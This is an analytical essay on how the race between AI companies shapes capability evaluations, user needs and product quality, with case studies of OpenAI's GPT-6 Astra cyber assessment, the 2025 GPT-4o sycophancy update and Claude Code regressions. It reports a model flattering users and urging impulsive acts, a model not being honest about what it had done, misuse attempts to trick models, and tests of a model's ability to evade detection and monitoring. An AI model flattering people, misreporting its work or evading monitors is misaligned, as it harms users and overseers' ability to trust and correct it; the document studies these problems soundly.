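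The 3/n rule does not apply to misusers, because they look for failures instead of meeting them at random. The examples that OpenAI collects from real use don't show how often a misuser would succeed either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, a misuser who tried ten times would be refused every time with a probability of 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, and the product has other safeguards besides the model's refusals. To account for repeated attempts, one set of tests in the system card counts a success for the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attacker is allowed.

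### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cybersecurity abilities is one of the most fully documented pre-launch assessments by any company. It began with a few days of internal tests in early August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on these tests and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. (The announcement predates 18 August, when some accounts say OpenAI made this judgement.) OpenAI therefore needed only days to find that the model might be dangerous, but did not establish that it was until 1 September.

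One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were already public, so descriptions of them, or even solutions, might have been in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August.

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, while producing far less text. But the test had only 20 tasks, so the scores are imprecise. A model that solved 16 of them, for example, could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. This is harder to attribute to memory, because information about unknown flaws couldn't have been in the training data.

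OpenAI then had experts test the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One of the successes came only after a further 12 hours of work, so testers who had stopped earlier would have recorded a failure. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because a failed test may mean only that the model lacked enough time, tools or help.

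Irregular's results were more mixed. On one set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on the targets with the strongest protection. It seems that even specialists can't reliably predict which challenges will be difficult for a model. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of those labelled Hard and only 30% of those labelled Medium.

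The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into two well-protected systems, while Irregular saw it fail against fully hardened ones. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of help. Applying the threshold also required deciding how many systems count as "many". OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. This seems the better error to risk, because wrongly concluding that Astra fell below the threshold would have left it with weaker safeguards than it needed.

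Because it found the model too dangerous for ordinary safeguards, OpenAI had to strengthen its protections, delay parts of the model's development and release, and limit who could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. The finding could also serve as advertising, but a company that cared only about publicity could have advertised the perfect score without taking on these restrictions.

The assessment is good evidence against the claim that companies launch models without knowing what they can do. OpenAI distrusted its best result, replaced the test, brought in experts and let an outside company check. Almost four weeks passed between the first warning and the launch, which is a long time if a rival can release a model at any moment.

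The cybersecurity assessment, however, covered only one dangerous ability, and mainly peak performance and misuse. OpenAI reported the results with safeguards set for vetted security workers, so they don't describe what an ordinary subscriber would get. Outside cybersecurity, the launch page advertises Astra as the world's best model for using a computer and lists a demonstration in which it fills in a US tax form. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, so OpenAI knew, and told its customers, that the model still failed a good deal of the time. Customers can't work out from a benchmark score or one successful tax form how often the model would get their own taxes wrong.

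In another test in the system card, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 out of 41, which was below the level that OpenAI associates with a High ability to speed up AI research. One more solved bug would have added 2.4 points. If we treat the 41 bugs as a random sample of such bugs, the true success rate could be from about 63% to 88%. On a test this small, a score just below a threshold is weak evidence that the model's ability is below it.

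### Measuring ability across models

Companies also want a measure that works for every model, to see how fast ability is growing. In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the text-prediction score OpenAI uses to track its progress. For each piece of text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what came next, and the company averages this over a large sample. The loss falls as predictions improve, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

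Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, lists three drawbacks he sees in using loss as a limit. First, loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a company can change the measured loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. Third, a limit on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

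Kaplan's examples of the first drawback compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

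GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3 on the index. Two models with nearly identical loss may also behave very differently on a single task (Patel, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own code, so trends in loss can be compared across companies but the values can't.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could manipulate a model's pre-training loss. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules.

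An index avoids some of these problems by measuring the finished model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and AECI uses the same method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks added, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of any one bad test, but it doesn't help if they all share a fault, such as contamination. A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. For example, in Irregular's shorter tests, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evading detection, almost the same rate as its predecessor.

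Kaplan suggests combining measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed in September to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would be more useful for understanding the training race than for judging whether a particular product is ready. They are also not easy to obtain. Writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

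For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what outsiders can check. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, even to Anthropic's own researchers.

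## Whether launches give users what they need

A company can know exactly what its model can do and still be wrong about what people want done. Demand, preference and need are easy to confuse. There is demand for a product if people use it. People prefer a product if they rate it highly or choose it over another. A product meets a need if it helps with a problem people would have had even without the product.

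Suppose 100 tenants whose landlords have kept their deposits ask chatbot A for help. It writes each of them a forceful, polished letter. Eighty give it a thumbs-up, and 30 get their money back. Another 100 tenants ask chatbot B, which first asks tedious questions about dates and paperwork, and sends some of them to a tribunal instead. Only 55 give it a thumbs-up, but 50 get their money back. Users prefer A, and demand for it is probably higher too, since satisfied tenants tell their friends. B is better at recovering deposits, which is what the tenants wanted, but the company sees their ratings and not whether they got their money back.

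### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of demand. Six of its seven authors had ties to OpenAI, which gave them access to data nobody else has. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no researcher read them. The sample excludes people under 18, people who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and everyone on a business or education plan.

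Most ChatGPT use had little to do with paid work. Work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, but other messages grew faster, so work's share fell from 47% to 27%. About two thirds of requests for writing help were to edit, translate or summarise text the user already had. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

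OpenAI has since published newer figures, which run to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports a fall in work's share from 51.6%. It would be a mistake to set the 32.2% beside the earlier study's 27% and conclude that work use has recovered, because the two series already differ by a few points in mid-2024. The main topics have changed as follows:

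| Topic | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | about 20% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% | 7.8% |

The first two columns come from Chatterji and colleagues. In the last column, the guidance figure comes from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, the information figure from Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), and the media figure, which is for the spring, from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). All the figures cover individual accounts only. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out company accounts and Codex probably understates business and technical use.

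Anthropic's customers use AI differently. In the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, even though the count excluded Claude Code, the product programmers use most.

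None of this shows directly that anyone's problem was solved, but the timing of requests offers a clue. If people use AI because they need it, their requests should follow events in their lives rather than product launches, and many do. Anthropic found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. But image-making's share of ChatGPT messages rose sharply in April 2025, right after OpenAI released a new image generator, then fell, though it stayed above its earlier level. Some of those users had presumably wanted pictures all along, while others were playing with a new tool.

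Chatterji and colleagues also measured preference, using a second classifier to detect signs of satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. One explanation is that the model is better at conversation than at code. Another is that users can see at once when a program doesn't run or a picture has the wrong number of fingers, but may not learn for months that advice was bad, so the higher ratios may partly reflect mistakes users hadn't noticed.

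### Launches and benchmark contests

Companies advertise both everyday uses and test scores. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises help with online forms, customer records and calendars, and says that Astra needs about 40 minutes for a computer task that took its predecessor 75, a difference that matters to someone waiting for the result. OpenAI also advertised near-perfect scores in research-level mathematics, which hardly anyone needs from a chatbot. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, opened its review by reporting that Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks, before describing the practical tasks its writers had tried, where Astra impressed them very much.

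The emphasis on coding is easier to defend than it looks from the consumer figures. Few ChatGPT messages concern programming, but Chatterji and colleagues think programmers may have moved to specialised tools, which businesses pay for. A launch can therefore meet the needs of the customers who bring in the most revenue while offering little to people with everyday requests, such as for a recipe.

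A higher score than a rival's is a poor sign that a model is more useful at work. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on its index of ability. One office's tasks are a small sample, and a model can be well worth using even if it can't replace an employee.

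User ratings no longer separate the leaders either. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in a public vote in March 2026 and OpenAI's scored 1,481, with xAI and Google in between. The 22-point gap is close to a tie. Stanford HAI expects competition to shift towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, which are closer to what a buyer needs.

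### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI badly misjudged its users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT the same day, according to TechRound's list. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one of them, GPT-4o, had been the default for most users. GPT-5 replaced the menu of models with a router, which reads each request and sends it either to a slower model that reasons at length or to a faster, less capable one.

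Users were furious about the GPT-5 launch. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reports that some had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Others found GPT-5 cold, or resented losing the choice of model. There were also simpler mistakes. A benchmark chart showed lower scores with much taller bars, which Altman called a "mega chart screwup", as Notebookcheck reported. The router also broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 August.

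In that post Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it for them by 11 August, and people cancelled subscriptions in the meantime (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Altman also promised higher usage limits and a warmer tone.

The race doesn't explain these problems very well, because GPT-5 was late. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the press reported delays in December 2024 and that Altman announced another in April 2025. An extra month of testing might have caught the router fault and would surely have caught the chart error. It probably wouldn't have revealed how attached people were to GPT-4o unless OpenAI had asked them. Benchmarks don't measure attachment, and testers who compare two anonymous answers aren't losing a model they have talked to for months.

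OpenAI's usage figures could also have misled it. A manager who ranks uses by volume would put relationships and personal reflection near the bottom, at 1.9% of messages. But at June 2025 volume, that was about 50 million messages a day, and the people who sent them may have cared more about the replies than people who wanted an email shortened.

The protests showed that there was demand for GPT-4o and that some people strongly preferred it. Whether it met a need is harder to say, and the answer probably differs between users. Someone who had spent weeks working out instructions that produced reliable summaries needed the model to stay the same, and its removal broke something that worked. A lonely person also has a real need, but missing a chatbot doesn't show that it was helping with the loneliness. People can also like a model because it flatters them, and that April OpenAI had withdrawn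 an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. The protesters were a self-selected group, and nobody knows how many other users were glad to have GPT-5 but didn't say so.

Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" when considering how long to keep older models such as GPT-4o. Usage measures demand, but it doesn't show whether users are getting what they need, because an hour that solved a problem counts the same as an hour that somebody later wished they had spent with a friend.

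Keeping both models for a few months would have been a less harmful mistake. It would have used some of OpenAI's computing power and made the launch less simple, but users who needed the old model could have switched when they were ready.

### What business buyers get

Companies that buy AI should be better than individuals at telling what they need from what they prefer, because they can compare what they spend with what they earn. There is little public evidence on their returns. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Caylent, told Nolan in September 2026 that many businesses were tightening their AI budgets and examining their returns more closely. A finance department may do the same with a successful product once the bill is large enough, so this doesn't mean that the returns were bad.

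In a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, 86% of respondents said Claude had made them faster, 82% said it had widened the range of what they could do, and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. Anthropic linked about 9,700 answers to records of use and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions over roughly three weeks. That makes the records less noisy, but it also removes many of the people who tried Claude and found it useless. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Finishing a report in half the time also benefits an employer only if someone uses the time saved for something useful.

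Frequent launches also create work for buyers. After four companies released models in the first week of September 2026, The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) argued that the real deadline pressure fell on the buyers who had to choose a model. A business that has built a model into its software should test a replacement before switching, because a model that is better on average may be worse at the task the business uses it for.

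Suppose such a test costs $8,000 in staff time, and the new model is 40% cheaper. A firm that spends $100,000 a month on AI recovers the cost in six days. A firm that spends $2,000 a month needs ten months, by which time the seller will probably have replaced the model again. Small buyers would do well to ignore most launches as long as the old model stays available. Sellers do sometimes withdraw old models, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though that removal applied to its consumer apps and not to software built on its models.

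Many buyers don't want the top model. Kharazian, the economist at Ramp, told Nolan that businesses were moving towards cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. This could mean that the cheaper models were good enough for the job, or only that the businesses had run out of budget. Either way, these customers did not think the top models' slightly greater ability was worth the price.

### The case from falling prices

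Competition has served buyers best on price. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of its flagship, Fable 5.1, which came out three weeks earlier. A customer who held off buying at the start of September could have had much the same ability for less money by the end of the month.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

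It is unclear how much of this users owe to rivalry. A monopolist's engineers would also have found cheaper ways to run a model, but the monopolist could have kept the savings. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and only half as fast two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors and better technology bring the price down. This pattern fits the view that racing helps customers, but it could also arise because engineers make the easiest savings first.

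The 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of ability, not to the best available model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running frontier models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, even as the price of any fixed benchmark score drops. Someone who needs help with emails therefore gains a great deal from the race, and gains most by using a model about as capable as the best one from a year earlier.

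Cheaper answers don't always make work much cheaper, either. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's post distinguished the price of thought from the price of trust, which includes retries, checks and the person who signs off the result. If a task costs $1 in model fees and $9 in checking, a 13-fold fall in the fees cuts the total from $10 to about $9.08. A more reliable model would save this customer more than a cheaper one. Another reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are paying part of the bill, so some of the fall may reflect AI companies' losses rather than better technology. Customers also benefit from a subsidy, but only until it ends.

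### From wide use to need

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and defenders of fast launches can build a simple argument on that:

1. More than a billion people use the product, mostly by choice.
2. People don't keep using a product that fails to help them.
3. Therefore the product meets needs on a vast scale.
4. Therefore the launches that produced it, and those that follow, serve users.

The second premise is roughly true of hammers but less true of products that are free, pleasant and hard to check. The tenants with the fierce letters, for example, would go back to chatbot A. Advertising makes the difference more important, because a company that sells advertisements earns money from visits whether or not those visits solve the user's problem. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) noted that growing personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business.

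OpenAI has some evidence that people keep using ChatGPT for good reasons. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is fairly impressive, but the count of tasks is a running total, so it can't fall even if someone tries a task once, gets a useless answer and never asks again.

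The amount of money people would accept to give up a product is a better guide to its value than the number of messages they send. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of consumer surplus, or value above what they paid, in 2024. The estimate comes from experiments in which people choose between having the technology and having money, so idle clicking can't be the whole explanation for its use. But it still relies on people's own judgement of what the product does for them, which confident bad advice distorts.

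The third step is still probably right. Tax returns, recipes and badly worded emails are real problems that people had long before 2022, and a billion people are unlikely to be wrong about all of them.

The fourth step is the weak one, because people can benefit from having a chatbot without benefiting from getting the next version in March instead of June. Chatterji and colleagues found that use rose over time in every group of users, however long ago they had joined, and offered two reasons: the models improved, and people slowly discovered new uses for abilities the models already had. If the first reason matters more, frequent launches explain much of the growth. If the second does, people would have found more to do with ChatGPT even if OpenAI had launched half as often. OpenAI could find out by leaving a random group of users on an older model for six months and comparing their results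 with those of other users, but it has published no such comparison.

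## What haste does to product quality

Somebody who gets a new model in March instead of June also gets the faults that three more months of work might have removed. The argument that racing makes products worse runs as follows:

1. A race shortens the time between building a product and releasing it.
2. With less time, a company finds fewer of the product's faults before release.
3. A fault costs users more if the company finds it after release.
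4. Therefore, racing leaves users worse off.

Each premise has exceptions. The documented changes to AI release dates are short, from 15 minutes to at most 20 days, and a company that fears a rival may hire more testers as well as hurry them. Some faults would remain after any amount of testing. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can repair it for all users at once. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the faults harm users more than getting the product sooner helps them.

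### Which faults more time would catch

Extra testing helps most with faults that are neither common nor very rare. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks a week and recognise every failure they see. If each task is an independent trial, their chances of catching a fault are:

| How often the fault appears | Caught within two weeks | Caught within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
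| 1 task in 2,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 2% | 4% |
| Any rate, but testers don't see it as a fault | 0% | 0% |

A company that cuts testing from four weeks to two is much more likely to miss a one-in-2,000 fault. The cut barely changes its chance of finding a one-in-100 fault, which testers will have found in the first two weeks, or a one-in-100,000 fault, which they would probably have missed anyway.

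The argument for releasing early and learning from use is strongest for very rare faults. These testers would take almost two years, on average, to encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, while customers giving the model a total of 10 million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times on the first day. But early release helps only if customers notice the fault, the company hears about it and fixes it, and the harm in the meantime isn't too serious.

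Google's AI Overviews, which place AI-written answers above search results, are a well-known example. Google let volunteers try such answers for a year before releasing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. A few more weeks of trials probably wouldn't have exposed these faults, because people rarely ask questions like how many rocks to eat.

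### Selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled a software company's choice between releasing a product early and repairing it early. The company writes a patch once and can then send it to any number of customers for almost nothing. So the more customers it has, the more it gains by releasing early with more faults and repairing them later.

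For example, suppose that repairing a fault after release costs a software company $1 million more than repairing it before, and that delaying the release to repair it loses $3 of profit per customer. With 100,000 customers, the delay costs $300,000, so the company waits. With 10 million customers, it costs $30 million, so the company releases the faulty version and patches it later. A toaster maker that faces the same loss from delay but would have to spend $50 per customer on a recall waits in both cases, because both costs grow in proportion to the number of customers.

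This calculation leaves out the harm the fault does to customers, unless they make the company pay for it. In the model, a monopolist still releases its software later than would be best for society, and with fewer faults, even though ignoring this harm gives it a reason to release early. This is probably because customers keep part of the benefit of getting the product sooner, and the monopolist doesn't count that part.

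An earlier version of the model, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), includes a second firm. The firm whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but customers gain from having it sooner and from better repairs afterwards. A race can therefore bring a release closer to the best date, but it can also make the release too early.

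Most people use chatbots that run on the company's own computers, and *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models software sold in this way. A company that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of any faults, but in the model it still does best by releasing earlier, with more faults, and fixing a smaller share of them than a company whose customers run the software. Companies that plan to fix faults later may therefore never fix some of them.

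However, August and Niculescu (2013) found that a company that relies on customers to report errors can sometimes profit more by delaying release. Competition may hurry repairs as well as releases. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found evidence in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that competition affects how long software vendors take to patch a flaw their products share.

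These models fit AI imperfectly. In them, a company can fix one fault without affecting the rest of the product, but retraining an AI model to remove one fault may also change its other behavior. The repair can therefore need as much testing as the original release. Bad advice is also harder for customers to spot than a crash. Hosted chatbots are easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect, because users don't have to install anything, but that isn't true of AI models with published weights.

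### Evidence from structural biology

Researchers need many comparable products and an objective way to score them to measure how haste affects quality. Both are available in structural biology but not in AI. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. The scientists deposit their results in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index.

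Hill and Stein could identify a race when several teams worked on the same protein at the same time. But scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not there is one. Hill and Stein therefore mainly compared proteins by their "potential", a prediction of how often other scientists would cite the work. They based this prediction on facts known before anyone had solved the structure.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size moves an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

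The estimated loss of quality shrank by only a tenth when Hill and Stein controlled for the protein's size and other signs of complexity, which suggests that important proteins being harder to solve explains little of the loss. They also looked at publicly funded consortia that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about publishing first. The quality of the consortia's work also fell with potential, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the consortia and other scientists, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. This is probably the fairest estimate, though it may be too low if the consortia also raced a little.

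In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17, but the first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. These answers are self-reported, and scientists may not like to admit that they cut corners, so the true effect on checking could be larger.

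Later teams that redid the structures recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the new team usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Some users of the database did not need them, since a rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories and companies were too coarse for designing drugs.

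Haste probably lowers quality in AI too, but not by the same amount as in biology. Hill and Stein expect haste to lower quality where quality comes from steady work and losing the race carries a real penalty. Much testing is steady work, and the penalty may not have to be large. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The size of the effect probably differs because AI companies answer to paying customers and can often repair a product in days. Competition also took more than four months off the biologists' high-potential projects, far more than rivals are known to have taken off any AI release.

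### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one faulty release in detail. On 24 April 2025, it began to roll out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI grades a model's answers with several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had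 been limiting flattery.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its written rules for models discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

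OpenAI therefore had good numbers and a few uneasy testers. It went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Its most important promise was to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It seems to have kept that promise in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. One of the problems, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026),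 was that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done.

It isn't clear that haste caused the GPT-4o failure, since OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. A longer trial of the same kind could even have made the mistake more likely, by making OpenAI more confident about releasing the wrong model. If 55% of users prefer a flattering model, a trial with 1,000 comparisons measures that preference to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 100,000 to within about 0.3.

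Extra time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its testers. The best argument for blaming the pace is that OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and a company releasing updates that often may never build the test it lacks. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account neither confirms it nor rules it out.

Use alone doesn't expose a fault if the company is measuring the wrong thing. Defenders of early release can say that public use exposed in two days a fault that OpenAI's whole review had missed, and OpenAI similarly argues that real use helps it spot subtle problems. But people in the small trial had used the same model and liked it. The trial presumably mostly counted ratings and preferences, while after the release people could also complain in words and post examples.

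### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a more recent case. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | How long it lasted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 34 days, from 4 March | Tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged which trade-off users wanted |
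| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 15 days, from 26 March | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 4 days, from 16 April | Coding quality fell, which several weeks of testing had not shown |

More weeks of the same tests would probably not have prevented any of the three faults. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and Anthropic's own staff, who use the tool. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant files, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic found the effect of the short-answer instruction when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It needed better tests to catch these two faults and a better understanding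 of its users' preferences to avoid the third.

Anthropic's account gives no sign that a rival made the company hurry. But a company explaining its own failure would rather blame a technical problem than admit it rushed, and this caveat also applies to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Both accounts are good evidence of what the tests missed but weaker evidence of how much pressure staff were under.

The episode also weakens the argument that companies learn from use. Complaints began in early March, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when three other bugs made Claude's answers worse. Meanwhile, users assumed that they were causing the problem themselves, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). A fault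 that makes every answer slightly worse may be harder to learn about from users than one that produces a few ridiculous answers.

### Faults and improvements together

Users can benefit from an early release even if it has more faults, provided the company fixes them quickly. Suppose the current model fails at 10% of tasks and its successor at 8%, but launching the successor four weeks early leaves in a fault that makes it fail at another 5%. The early launch lowers the failure rate by 2 percentage points for 28 days, but the fault raises it by 5 points on each day it lasts. Users benefit overall if the company fixes the fault within 11 days.

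OpenAI took about five days to withdraw the flattering update, and two of Anthropic's three faults lasted longer than 11 days. The 11-day limit depends on made-up numbers and treats all failures alike. A programmer can run failed code again, but someone whom a chatbot encouraged to act on an angry impulse may suffer harm that outweighs the benefit of a month of slightly better answers.

Measured quality usually rises from one release to the next, as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in some ways, and people disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was an improvement.

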